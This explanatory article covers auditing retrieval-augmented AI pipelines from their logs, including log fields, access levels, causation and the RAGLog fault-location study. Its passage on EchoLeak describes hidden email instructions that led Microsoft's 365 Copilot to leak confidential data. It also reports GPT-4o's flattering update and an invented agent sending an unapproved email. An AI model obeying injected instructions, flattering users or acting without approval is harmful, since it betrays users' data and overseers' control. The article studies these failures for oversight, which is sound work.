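# Auditing staged AI pipelines from their logs, without access to the chain of thought

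## What is a staged AI pipeline, and what does its log hold?

A staged AI pipeline is an AI system that produces its output in separate stages, each with an input and an output that software can record. For example, in a company chatbot that consults the staff handbook, one component turns an employee's question into a search query, another runs the search, and a language model writes the reply. Another component may grade the reply or store it for later use. The log records what each stage received and returned during a run, which covers everything from one question to its answer.

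Logs matter to auditors partly because auditors usually can't read the chain of thought (CoT), the long private text that many current language models write before they answer. The companies that sell access to these models mostly keep that text to themselves. So an outsider who wants to know why a pipeline gave a particular answer has to start with the log, and much of what they can learn depends on what it contains.

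### The stages of a run

Many staged pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for each question and a language model uses them to write its answer. A firm's internal leave policy, for example, is not in the model's training data, and retraining the model whenever the policy changes would be expensive. A search over the firm's own files can instead supply the relevant paragraph when the model answers. Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into passages and stores each passage with a numerical representation of its meaning. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens afterwards into five stages: rewriter, embedder, retriever, reranker and generator.

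The rewriter is a language model that rephrases the user's question to improve the search. It takes an instruction and the question, and returns one or more queries. A useful log keeps the original question next to every rewrite, along with the versions of the model and the prompt template, which is the fixed text into which the software inserts the question. An auditor can then compare the question with its rewrites, because a rewriter can add a condition the user never set, such as a year, and every later stage will look reasonable when checked only against the wrong query.

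The embedder converts the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. An auditor needs the version of the embedding model and the exact text that went in, because a misspelled name or a query cut off halfway will distort the search. The vector itself is nearly useless to a human reader.

The retriever compares the query's vector with the stored vectors and returns the closest passages, each with a similarity score. For each passage, the log should hold an identifier, the score, and the version of the source document, which people tend to forget. If the personnel department overwrites its leave policy under the same file name, an identifier recorded in March will point in June to a text that the system never used. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a small software library for recording such runs, deals with this by storing a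 hash of each retrieved passage, a short fingerprint computed from the content that changes if a single character does. The hash identifies the text the system used without copying a confidential document into the log, but an auditor still needs the old document to read what it said.

A reranker then compares the query with the retrieved passages, reorders the passages and passes on only the best ones. In the experiments of Naveed and colleagues, it could receive up to 64 candidates, and the generator got six. The log should keep both the reranker's input and output lists, since comparing them shows which passages didn't reach the generator. Of the five open-source pipelines in the same study, only three have a reranker and only two have a rewriter.

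The generator is the language model that writes the answer. Its input is the assembled prompt, the complete text produced when the software fills the template with instructions, question and passages. This is one of the most useful fields in the log because it shows what the model received, which may differ from what the designers intended. The model's settings also affect the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a set of weighted possibilities, so two runs with identical prompts can produce different answers. The temperature setting controls how readily the model picks an unlikely token. Some services accept a seed, a number meant to make the draws repeatable, but according to the field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, equal seeds only make equal results "more likely".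 The same list has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. In its example, a request for "gpt-4" may be answered by "gpt-4-0613", so an auditor needs the second field to know which model wrote the text.

Naveed and colleagues' account ends at the generator, but many pipelines also have a feedback stage, which scores, criticises or corrects the output, or stores the output or its rating for later use. Its input is the answer, often with the question and the passages, and its output may be a number, a comment, a revised answer or a database entry. OpenTelemetry provides fields for the name of the measure, the score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and the evaluator's free-text explanation. An auditor would also want to know who or what gave the rating and where it went next. When ratings are used in later training, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian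 (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, ask for a record of the resulting datasets and the training runs that used them.

### How the log comes about, and what it leaves out

Timestamps on every entry let an auditor put the calls in order and match a run to the configuration that was live at the time. Matching a run to its configuration can be difficult. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which model version, prompt templates and generation settings were in use that day. The researchers observe that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A log entry that identifies a template by its version number is useful only if someone has kept that version.

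Developers can produce a log by adding recording code to the application, usually with the help of a standard such as OpenTelemetry, or by placing a proxy between the application and the outside services it calls. Naveed and colleagues used a proxy, which let them leave the application's code unchanged. It stores the address, request and response content, status code and timestamps of each call, and another copy of the proxy in front of the pipeline stores the user's question and the final answer. The raw entries contain no stage names, and stages such as the rewriter and the generator often use the same service, so the researchers had to write software that infers each entry's stage from the address, the model name and the order of calls. Two of their five pipelines search the document database inside their own process, so no retrieval call crosses the network for the proxy to record. For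 these, the researchers reconstructed the retrieved passages from what the reranker received. In such a pipeline without a reranker, the only remaining trace of the retriever's work would be the passages in the generator's prompt.

Recording code also leaves gaps. OpenTelemetry's list, which the project has since moved to a separate repository, has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version, a document's version or a reranker. It recommends recording at least an identifier and a score for each retrieved document, so a log can follow the recommendation and still lack the passages' text. Arize, a company that makes monitoring software, publishes conventions that include the identifier, score and content of a reranker's input documents. A 2024 edition, Arize's *Semantic Conventions*, also has a field for the prompt template's version. How much an auditor finds may therefore depend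 on which convention the recording code follows.

A more serious problem is that the log often omits the text itself. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, made capturing prompts and answers optional and required that users be able to turn it off, partly for privacy. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that the recording library for OpenAI's services stores prompts and answers only if the developer enables this. An organisation that accepts the defaults may therefore have a log of model names, durations and token counts, but none of the model's input or output text.

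### An example: twelve weeks or sixteen

This invented case has a log in much better condition than that. An employee asks a benefits assistant how many weeks of parental leave employees get. The retriever finds three passages. Passage A, from the 2026 policy, grants 16 weeks. Passage B, from the 2023 policy, grants 12 weeks. Passage C is about parking permits. The assistant answers "12 weeks". Its log holds the following.

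| Stage | Received | Returned | Also on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | "How many weeks of parental leave does an employee get?" | "parental leave entitlement, number of weeks" | Model version, template version |
| Embedder | The rewritten query | A vector | Model version |
| Retriever | The vector | A (score 0.86), B (0.84), C (0.41) | Passage identifiers, hash of each passage |
| Reranker | The query and A, B, C | A, B, C, in that order | Model version |
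| Generator | Assembled prompt: instructions, question, full text of A, B and C with their policy years | "12 weeks" | Model version, template version, temperature 0.7 |
| Feedback | Question, passages, answer | "Supported: passage B grants 12 weeks" | Evaluator's model version |

Every row also has a timestamp.

A plain transcript would contain only the question and the words "12 weeks". A reader who knows the current policy could tell that the answer is out of date, but not why. Perhaps nobody added the 2026 policy to the database, the rewriter inserted "2023" into the query, the retriever missed passage A, the reranker cut it, or the software lost it when shortening the prompt. The log rules out all of these explanations. It shows that passage A reached the generator complete, with its year, and in first place. It also shows that the old policy was still in the database, which a reviewer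 might reasonably consider the real mistake, whatever the model then did with it.

The log does not show why the generator wrote "12". The most obvious source is passage B, but the figure could also come from the model's training data, since US federal law guarantees many employees twelve weeks of unpaid leave. In that case, the model might have written "12" even without passage B in the prompt. If it used B, it may have failed to take the years into account, inferred that the older policy still covered this employee, or followed B because its wording was closer to the question. Because the temperature was 0.7, it is also possible that most runs on the same prompt would end in "16 weeks" and this run was an exception. Rerunning the pipeline without passage B would provide evidence about some of these possibilities that the log does not contain. No log can establish that the 2026 policy applies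 to this employee, which is a question for the personnel department.

The entry from the feedback stage names passage B, but it doesn't show that the generator used that passage. The evaluator is a separate model that compared the finished answer with the passages and found one that agrees. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the records that AI systems leave behind, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it, and point out that either can occur without the other. Passage B supports "12 weeks" whether or not the generator used it. Ojewale and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own proposal, writing that audit trails give traceability "but not causal explanation".

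### The chain of thought and why customers do not have it

The text that one would most like to consult at this point is the generator's chain of thought. Models that reason in this way first write out intermediate work and then the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes the model as restating the task, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping those that fail. The amount varies. OpenAI, in its own guide to reasoning models, puts it at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. In the parental-leave case the text might contain a remark that the 2026 policy covers only births after a certain date, and such a remark would at once suggest an explanation that nothing else in the log suggests. (Whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide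 to what produced its answer is a further matter.)

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic do not receive the raw chain of thought. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output and reports how many there were, but it returns the reasoning only as opaque or encrypted items, with a summary if the customer asks for one. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. On its newer models, the reasoning field is empty by default, though customers can opt in to a summary written by a different model. On several models, the service may also refuse a request to repeat the reasoning in the answer. Customers do get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. A complete log may therefore contain the chain of thought in a form that only the provider's servers can read.

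The main reason the companies give for withholding the reasoning is distillation, the practice of training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to its customers, says that it encrypts the reasoning to hinder unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale, and argues that models trained this way can acquire dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards. It adds that encryption protects any private information in the reasoning when a transcript is shared or leaked. OpenAI likewise counts some of its rules for handling reasoning items among its safeguards against distillation, and an older guide, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, says that users see the reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". These measures are not aimed at auditors, but hiding the text from a competitor posing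 as a customer also hides it from real customers and anyone they hire to examine their systems.

Models that an organisation runs on its own computers are an exception. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss (the numbers that make up the trained model). Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host the model through a common chat interface to return the raw chain of thought unless a request excludes it. OpenAI does not offer this for the models it hosts itself. The log of a benefits assistant built on gpt-oss could therefore include the chain of thought, if somebody had decided to store it.

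### Four kinds of access

An auditor's possible findings depend on which of four kinds of access the auditor has. Log access means the auditor may only read the log. With rerun access, the auditor may also run the same pipeline again with chosen changes, such as removing passage B from the prompt or setting the temperature to zero. Reasoning access means the auditor may read the raw chain of thought; another model's summary does not count, because it omits parts of the reasoning. White-box access means the auditor may inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

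A stronger kind of access does not always include the weaker ones. A provider could show an auditor the reasoning behind one disputed answer and still refuse any reruns, while an organisation that runs gpt-oss on its own machines can grant all four kinds. More commonly, a firm builds its assistant on a hosted model. It can read its own log, if it kept one, and rerun its own pipeline for as long as the provider offers that model version. The firm can pass both kinds of access on to an outside auditor, but only the provider can grant reasoning access or white-box access.

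## What must an audit establish?

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. In the parental-leave case, the log showed which passages the assistant received but not why it wrote "12 weeks". An audit can try to answer five questions, which require different evidence.

| Question | In the parental-leave case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which passages reached the generator, and what did it write? | A log with the text that each stage received and returned |
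| Did it break a rule? | May the assistant answer from an outdated policy? | The log and the wording of the rule in force that day |
| Which stage or input caused the output? | Would the answer have been different without passage B? | A comparison of the stages in the log, and reruns with one thing changed |
| By what internal process did the model get from input to output? | Did the model miss the policy years, or take them into account and misjudge them? | The chain of thought, or the model's weights and activations, though neither is sure to settle it |
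| What is the system disposed to do in other cases? | Would it also use old policies for sick pay? | Many runs on varied inputs |

The questions get harder roughly in this order. A good log may be enough to establish what happened and whether it broke a rule, because both concern a run that took place. To say what caused the output, an auditor has to know something about how a different run would have gone, such as one without passage B. The model's internal process leaves little trace in an ordinary log. For other cases, a log holds only the questions that employees happened to ask.

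An auditor can know what caused an output and still not know how the model produced it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal the recipient's confidential data. The email was a cause of the leak, but the public facts don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the model's reasoning as well as detailed logs, although they warn that written reasoning does not always match the process behind the output.

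Dispositions can be hard to explain even with full access to the model. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI, which could inspect everything about its own model, offered only a hypothesis that several training changes, each apparently beneficial, may together have caused the flattery.

### Deciding whether a run broke a rule

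*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how to establish what happened and whether it was allowed. The paper is about agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, such as by sending emails or querying databases, but most of its framework also applies to other staged pipelines. It distinguishes three terms. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with a policy and who is responsible if it didn't. Auditability is a property of systems that produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. Even excellent auditors can learn very little if the system kept no usable evidence.

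In this framework, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ):

- s is the action under audit, here the reply "12 weeks".
- c is the context in which it occurred, here a run with both the 2023 and the 2026 policy in the prompt.
- ν is the finding, "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy.
- r is the component responsible, or a chain that runs from the component that acted back to whoever started the process.
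- σ is the protection of the record against later changes. If staff can edit the log unnoticed, the other four parts lose much of their value.

The finding ν depends on which fields the log contains. Suppose the firm requires that prompts contain only policies in force on the day of the run. To check a run, an auditor needs its date and the version of each document. If the log holds only passage identifiers and similarity scores, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant complied, and more entries of the same kind would not help. A log that follows OpenTelemetry's field list could easily have this problem, because the list has no field for a document's version.

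Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let G be the set of fields that the log preserves across all the steps relevant to the rule. If F contains a field that is missing from G, the rule is undecidable from that log, because a verdict requires every field in F to be in G. The researchers call this "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

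The proposition is a little too strict for rules with several conditions. For example, a rule might require that a reply have a manager's approval and go out before noon. If the log shows that the reply went out at 2 p.m., that proves a violation, even if the log has no field for approvals. The missing field matters only when the recorded fields don't settle whether the rule was broken.

The framework also covers only structural rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues give the example that it can't check whether an agent has disclosed information that could identify a customer. Someone has to read the text of the message and judge it, which takes some knowledge of the customer but not necessarily the model's reasoning.

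Organisations usually make claims about many runs at once. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends the framework to such claims. To be auditable, a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The paper's example is a firm that says "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment.

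An auditor can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. A claim about a whole month's emails is much easier to contradict than to support. In Zhao and colleagues' invented records, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of one email, but the log of the server that issues permissions contains no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the records include every such email and that each one complied. For another email, the server's log is lost. The researchers call that case undecidable, because the permission may have been issued and its record lost.

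Neither framework has been fully tested. Nian and colleagues tested mechanisms separately, always with tools they had developed, and have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Zhao and colleagues report no test of their method on real records.

### Records of the whole process

The responsibility chain in the leave case would run from the generator through the assistant to the employee who asked the question. It would leave out whoever failed to remove the 2023 policy from the database, even though that may be the person the firm most needs to find.

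An older idea, reviewability, covers such people. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) ask for records of the whole process around an automated decision, including what people did before and after it. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Commissioning includes buying the system and assessing its likely effects, and decision-making includes the consequences of each decision. Unlike a log of individual runs, reviewable records for the benefits assistant would show who was responsible for keeping the policy database current and whether anyone tested the assistant with two conflicting policies.

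Cobbe and colleagues base their approach on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision generally considers whether the official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, but they must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check an automated system against that requirement by looking at the factors its designers selected, the training data, the inputs to the particular decision and any outputs on which a person relied. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the model's workings.

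The researchers want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them, so a court and an engineer may need different ones. They don't want organisations to record everything, because that threatens privacy and a reviewer may fail to find the important parts. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) treat reviewability as an alternative conception of auditability and combine the two. Combining them seems sensible for staged pipelines, where a wrong answer may begin with a stage's output or with a decision somebody made months earlier.

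### What counts as a cause

A factor caused an output if the output would have been different had the factor been different. This definition is counterfactual because it refers to something that didn't happen. Passage B caused the answer "12 weeks" if the assistant would have written something else without it. Courts usually apply the same idea as the "but for" test. In the example from *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023), a vaccine caused a man's heart inflammation if and only if he would not have developed it but for the vaccine.

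The definition refers only to inputs and outputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The applicant learns which external fact the decision depended on, but not the internal logic that connects income to loans.

The simple test fails when there is a backup. In a case from *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), an assassin poisons a drink while a second assassin stands ready to do the same. The victim would have died anyway, so by this test the poisoner did not cause the death. Prompts can contain backups too. If two copies of the 2023 policy reached the generator, removing either one might leave the answer at "12 weeks", even though removing both would change it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses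 a definition that handles such cases by also considering altered circumstances, such as a prompt in which the other copy is already missing. It is difficult to decide which alterations to allow, and the definition has gone through several versions.

If an auditor changes the rewriter's query, the retriever may find other passages, which would change the generator's prompt. A different answer would then show that the query mattered, but not that the generator had handled its original prompt badly. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information in the counterfactual case as in the actual one. By that standard, an auditor who suspects the generator should leave its prompt unchanged.

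An output may also depend on several stages at once. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress. If either the recent messages or the classifier had been missing, the report might not exist, so both may be causes. An auditor who tests only the complete application will see the report but not how the components combined to produce it.

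The cause of one output is also different from a general tendency. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates this with a headache. Experiments can help answer whether aspirin would relieve Ann's headache, which is a question about what aspirin tends to do. Courts usually have to decide questions about a single event, such as whether aspirin cured a headache Ann has already had.

Suppose the benefits assistant writes "12 weeks" in 60 of every 100 runs with passage B in the prompt, and in 20 of every 100 without it. Passage B makes the answer more likely, but some of the 60 runs might have ended in "12 weeks" anyway, and the auditor can't tell whether the disputed run was one of them. At most 20 of the 60 could have ended that way without passage B, so the probability that it made the difference in the disputed run is at least 40 out of 60, or two thirds, and could be as high as 1.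 More reruns would make the rates more precise, but a range would remain. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that this uncertainty about a single case remains even with the best possible data on general effects.

### Causes and reasons

Something can cause a decision without being a reason for it. A reason here is a consideration that supports the conclusion and that the decision was based on. Suppose that removing passage C, the one about parking permits, changed the answer to "16 weeks". Passage C would then be a cause of the original answer, perhaps because the extra text affected how the model processed the two policies. But it would not be a reason, because a parking rule has no bearing on how much leave anyone gets.

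Researchers disagree about how much an outsider can learn about an agent's reasons from its behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a causal model to define intention formally in terms of the reasons for an agent's decision. They argue that this definition can be used to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) sets a more demanding standard, under which a court would need to know the agent's own model of the world to distinguish intent from recklessness. A court can often assume that a human defendant knew what any ordinary person would have known, but AI systems vary too much in design for that assumption to be safe.

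### Whether compliance depends on the reasoning

Many rules concern conduct, so an auditor can apply them without knowing the reasoning behind an action. If a rule forbids outdated policies in the prompt, including the 2023 policy breaks it, whatever the model did with the text. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the unapproved email breaks the firm's policy even if the agent had a good reason for sending it.

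Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), one model condensed the record of each agent run into a ledger of actions and outcomes, and another checked the ledger alone for policy violations. Across 900 runs, a fairly small model separated violations from compliant runs at least as well when it read narrative ledgers as when it read the full records. The ledgers sometimes missed evidence in long tool outputs and in the contents of messages, so an auditor would still want the original log. A stronger model might also get more out of the full record than this one did.

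Some rules are about motives. US discrimination law, for example, distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. According to *Fairness in AI* (2024), a claim of disparate treatment requires proof that someone was intentionally treated worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or gender. A claim of disparate impact requires no proof of intent. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a hiring model that selects men at a higher rate than women although it doesn't explicitly screen for gender. An auditor could find that difference by comparing outcomes. To find out whether the model rejected a particular woman because of her gender, the auditor might well want to read the model's reasoning.

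A counterfactual test can establish part of what an audit needs. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) argues that a legal explanation must show how certain factors affected a particular outcome, but need not reveal the system's internal contents. For example, a finding that race played an improper role in a loan decision is a sufficient explanation in law. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a measure of direct discrimination and proves that an AI system's external behaviour places upper and lower bounds on it. Behaviour gives no such bounds for another measure, based on counterfactual fairness.

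Such tests can also miss discrimination that works through a proxy for the protected characteristic. An auditor might change "female" to "male" on an application and get the same rejection because the model had responded to the name of a women's college. The auditor could change that too, but only after thinking of it. A chain of thought that mentioned the college would suggest the right test, but the model could also respond to the college without mentioning it.

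The objection also leaves open whose intent matters. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that if discrimination depends on the decision-maker's state of mind, as some accounts hold, it is doubtful whether an algorithm can discriminate at all. The wrong might instead lie with the people whose biased judgements became the training data. Emails about the choice of hiring criteria may give a court better evidence of an employer's intent than anything the model wrote, and reviewability would preserve such records.

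## Can the log show which stage failed?

In a pipeline with a few fixed stages, software that reads only the log can find most of the faulty stages, but the log often can't show whether a faulty stage caused the wrong answer. In long runs with several cooperating agents, even finding the step that went wrong is hard.

A stage is faulty if, given the input it received, it should have produced a different output. A developer with test questions can find faulty stages by starting from the wrong answers and working backwards. This isn't possible in everyday operation, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with the pipeline's. Naveed and colleagues built a tool, RAGLog, for this situation. It checks every stage of every run, including runs whose answers look fine, without using a reference answer.

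### How RAGLog checks each stage

RAGLog sorts the logged calls into stages using fixed rules, then uses a language model to sort any calls the rules can't. The rules alone correctly sorted all 80,778 calls from the five pipelines in the study. With the language model's help, RAGLog also sorted 156 of 158 calls to services that none of those pipelines use. It then copies the content of each call into a standard form so the same checks work on every pipeline.

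Some checks simply compare words, such as looking for a name or date that is in the user's question but missing from the rewritten query. Others use a small embedding model to measure how similar the question is to the retrieved passages. Checks that require reading comprehension use a language model, for example to detect that a passage is about a different person with the same name.

In one check, the language model traces information through the pipeline by listing the facts the question calls for and looking for each in the retrieved passages. If no passage contains a fact, the retriever probably failed. If the fact appears only in passages that the reranker cut, the reranker probably failed. If the fact reached the generator but the answer omits or misstates it, the generator probably made the mistake. In the parental-leave case, this check should point to the generator, which received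 passage A but wrote a different number. The assistant's feedback stage missed the error because it only looked for a passage that agreed with the answer.

No single check decides whether a stage is faulty. RAGLog has a separate statistical classifier for each stage *s*, trained on runs with labelled faults. The classifier takes the measurements *x* from all the stages, since a bad query may be easiest to recognise from the irrelevant passages it brings back. It combines three standard models into one estimate of the probability that the stage is faulty:

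p_s(x) = ⅓ · logistic regression + ½ · gradient-boosted trees + ⅙ · extremely randomised trees

RAGLog flags the stage if this probability reaches a threshold. The researchers set each threshold on the training runs so that RAGLog would wrongly flag at most 10% of the cases in which that stage was sound.

### Testing it on natural and injected faults

To test RAGLog, Naveed and colleagues put 300 questions to each of the five pipelines without tampering with anything, which gave 1,500 natural runs. Labelling every stage by hand would have taken too long, so two language models judged which stages were really faulty. Unlike RAGLog, these judges could see the reference answer and the passages that contained the evidence. A third model decided when the two disagreed.

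The judges agreed on 94% of the decisions, but most stages are sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.72 overall and only 0.47 for the rewriter. Nobody checked the test labels by hand, and when the researchers reviewed 64 doubtful labels in the training data, they corrected 19. So the results measure how well RAGLog agrees with better-informed language models, which is not quite the same as how often it is right.

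By these labels, 551 of the 1,500 runs (37%) had at least one faulty stage, and 202 of those still produced a correct final answer. Of the 357 runs with a wrong answer, 252 (71%) had a faulty stage before the generator. The generator was faulty most often, in 329 runs, followed by the retriever in 227.

Some kinds of natural fault are rare (the embedder was faulty in only 10 runs), and nobody knows for certain where a natural fault began, so the researchers also introduced faults on purpose. Their logging proxy changed one stage's input or output while the pipeline was running. It might add a wrong year to the rewritten query, misspell a name before the embedder received it, or remove the passages containing the evidence from the search results. The later stages then worked with the altered material, as they would after a real fault.

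For comparison, the researchers gave the same logs to two general-purpose coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, the same small model that RAGLog uses for its checks, and Codex ran on the stronger GPT-5.5.

They scored all three systems with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged stages that really are faulty. Recall is the share of faulty stages that the system flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

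F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 stages are faulty, and a tool flags 80, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. Its F1 is about 0.67. A tool that flags every stage has perfect recall but gets a low F1 because its precision is poor. A tool that flags only the most blatant fault also gets a low F1, because its precision is high but its recall is poor.

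| | Precision, natural | Recall, natural | F1, natural | Precision, injected | Recall, injected | F1, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Codex | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On natural faults, RAGLog did much better than the agents, which missed more than half of the faulty stages. On injected faults, the three performed similarly, and RAGLog's lead over Codex was not statistically significant. Naveed and colleagues suggest that some injected faults, such as a wrong year or a query cut in half, are easier to spot in a log. If so, a test that used only injected faults would make fault location look easier than it is.

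RAGLog has higher recall but also raises more false alarms. It flagged at least one stage in 13.6% of the natural runs that had no fault, compared with 5.4% for Claude Code and 4.0% for Codex. Its F1 on natural faults fell to 0.67 when the researchers trained it on four pipelines and tested it on the unfamiliar fifth. An auditor using such a tool on a firm's own pipeline should expect a score closer to 0.67, or worse, since the researchers haven't tested RAGLog on a system with real users.

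### A faulty stage may not be the cause

Naveed and colleagues labeled a stage before the generator as faulty in 71% of the runs with wrong answers. They write in places that these earlier stages caused the wrong answers, but the labels don't establish this, because the answers might have been wrong even without the fault. The 551 faulty runs contained 670 faults, so in some runs more than one stage was faulty.

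Suppose the rewriter in the parental-leave case had added "2023" to the query, and the search had still found both policies. The rewriter would be faulty, because the employee never mentioned 2023. The generator would also be faulty, because it had the current policy and gave the old figure. A log could reveal both faults, but it could not show whether the assistant would have answered "16 weeks" after a correct query, so it would not establish that the rewriter was a cause of the wrong answer.

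A stage can also fail in a run that produces a correct answer. In an example from the RAGLog paper, an employee asks what GDPR stands for, and the retriever misses the passage that explains it. The generator still answers correctly from its training data. The same failure would do harm if the question were about the company's own procedures, because the model would have no other source for the answer. RAGLog correctly identified a faulty stage in 71% of the 202 runs that had a fault but a correct answer, compared with 29% for Claude Code and 16% for Codex.

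The injected faults show how often a pipeline still answers correctly when something goes wrong. The researchers injected them only into questions that the same pipeline had already handled without any fault. A wrong answer after the injection is therefore fairly good evidence that the injected fault caused it, although a language model's answers also vary by chance.

| Stage changed | Runs | Judges confirmed a fault at that stage | Wrong answer in the confirmed runs |
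|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 60 | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | 150 | 150 | 19 |
| Retriever | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Reranker | 60 | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | 150 | 33 | 17 |

Faults in the query often did no harm. When the injector misspelled the key name in 74 queries, only three answers were wrong, presumably because the search still found what the generator needed. Losing the evidence was far more serious, and 49 of the 50 confirmed retriever faults ended in a wrong answer. Adding passages about similar people or things to distract the generator usually did not lead to a wrong answer. Pipelines probably tolerate even more faults than the table suggests, because the researchers picked these 480 runs from a set of 634 and favoured those with confirmed faults.

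A correct answer can also hide a problem in the documents. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026), a small study from the company Mentomy AI, found several cases in which the answer matched the reference although the retrieved passages contradicted each other. Even if the benefits assistant had answered "16 weeks", its prompt would still have contained two conflicting policies.

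The earliest flagged stage is still a sensible place to start when repairing a pipeline. In the 349 runs with both a fault and a wrong answer, RAGLog's earliest flag matched the earliest faulty stage 78% of the time. But an auditor needs more evidence, such as a rerun with the flagged stage's output corrected, before reporting that the stage caused the wrong answer.

### When a pipeline loses the document it chose

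Some faults occur between stages. Suppose a component of the benefits assistant correctly picks the 2026 leave policy to consult but passes only its title to a search engine, which returns five other documents. The generator may use those documents correctly, but it never receives the policy.

Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, measured how often this happens. They used 600 questions about tables whose cells link to Wikipedia passages. Three language models each chose one linked page per question. The researchers then tried nine ways of turning that choice into the five passages given to a final model, the reader. They focused on 1,463 cases in which one of the three models chose the page that the dataset links to the answer.

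Looking up the chosen page by its identifier always delivered it, but searching for its title among 286,270 passages sometimes failed. A keyword search over the passages' text missed the page in 389 cases, or 26.6%. The best search method, which combined several rankings and then reranked the results, failed to deliver it in 14 cases, or 1.0%. In six of those 14, the page ranked seventh or eighth, just too low to reach the reader, and in the other eight it wasn't in the top 20.

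Losing the page seems to make a correct answer much less likely. Across different passage lists for the same question, the share of exactly correct answers was 28.6 to 31.0 percentage points higher when the page was present. The lists also differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a more direct test on 64 cases. Removing only the chosen page lowered the share of correct answers by 77.6 points, while removing another passage of similar length made little difference. The researchers picked these cases because the page had seemed decisive in earlier runs, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

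To check for this kind of loss, an auditor needs only a log that identifies the chosen document and the passages that reached the reader, in a form that lets the two be matched. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the choice was good. Benchmarks usually check whether the search found the document that the dataset's creators linked to the answer. When Vohra and colleagues applied both checks to the same keyword searches, using the original questions, the results differed in 106 of 1,792 cases. A report that gives only a retrieval score should therefore name the document it refers to.

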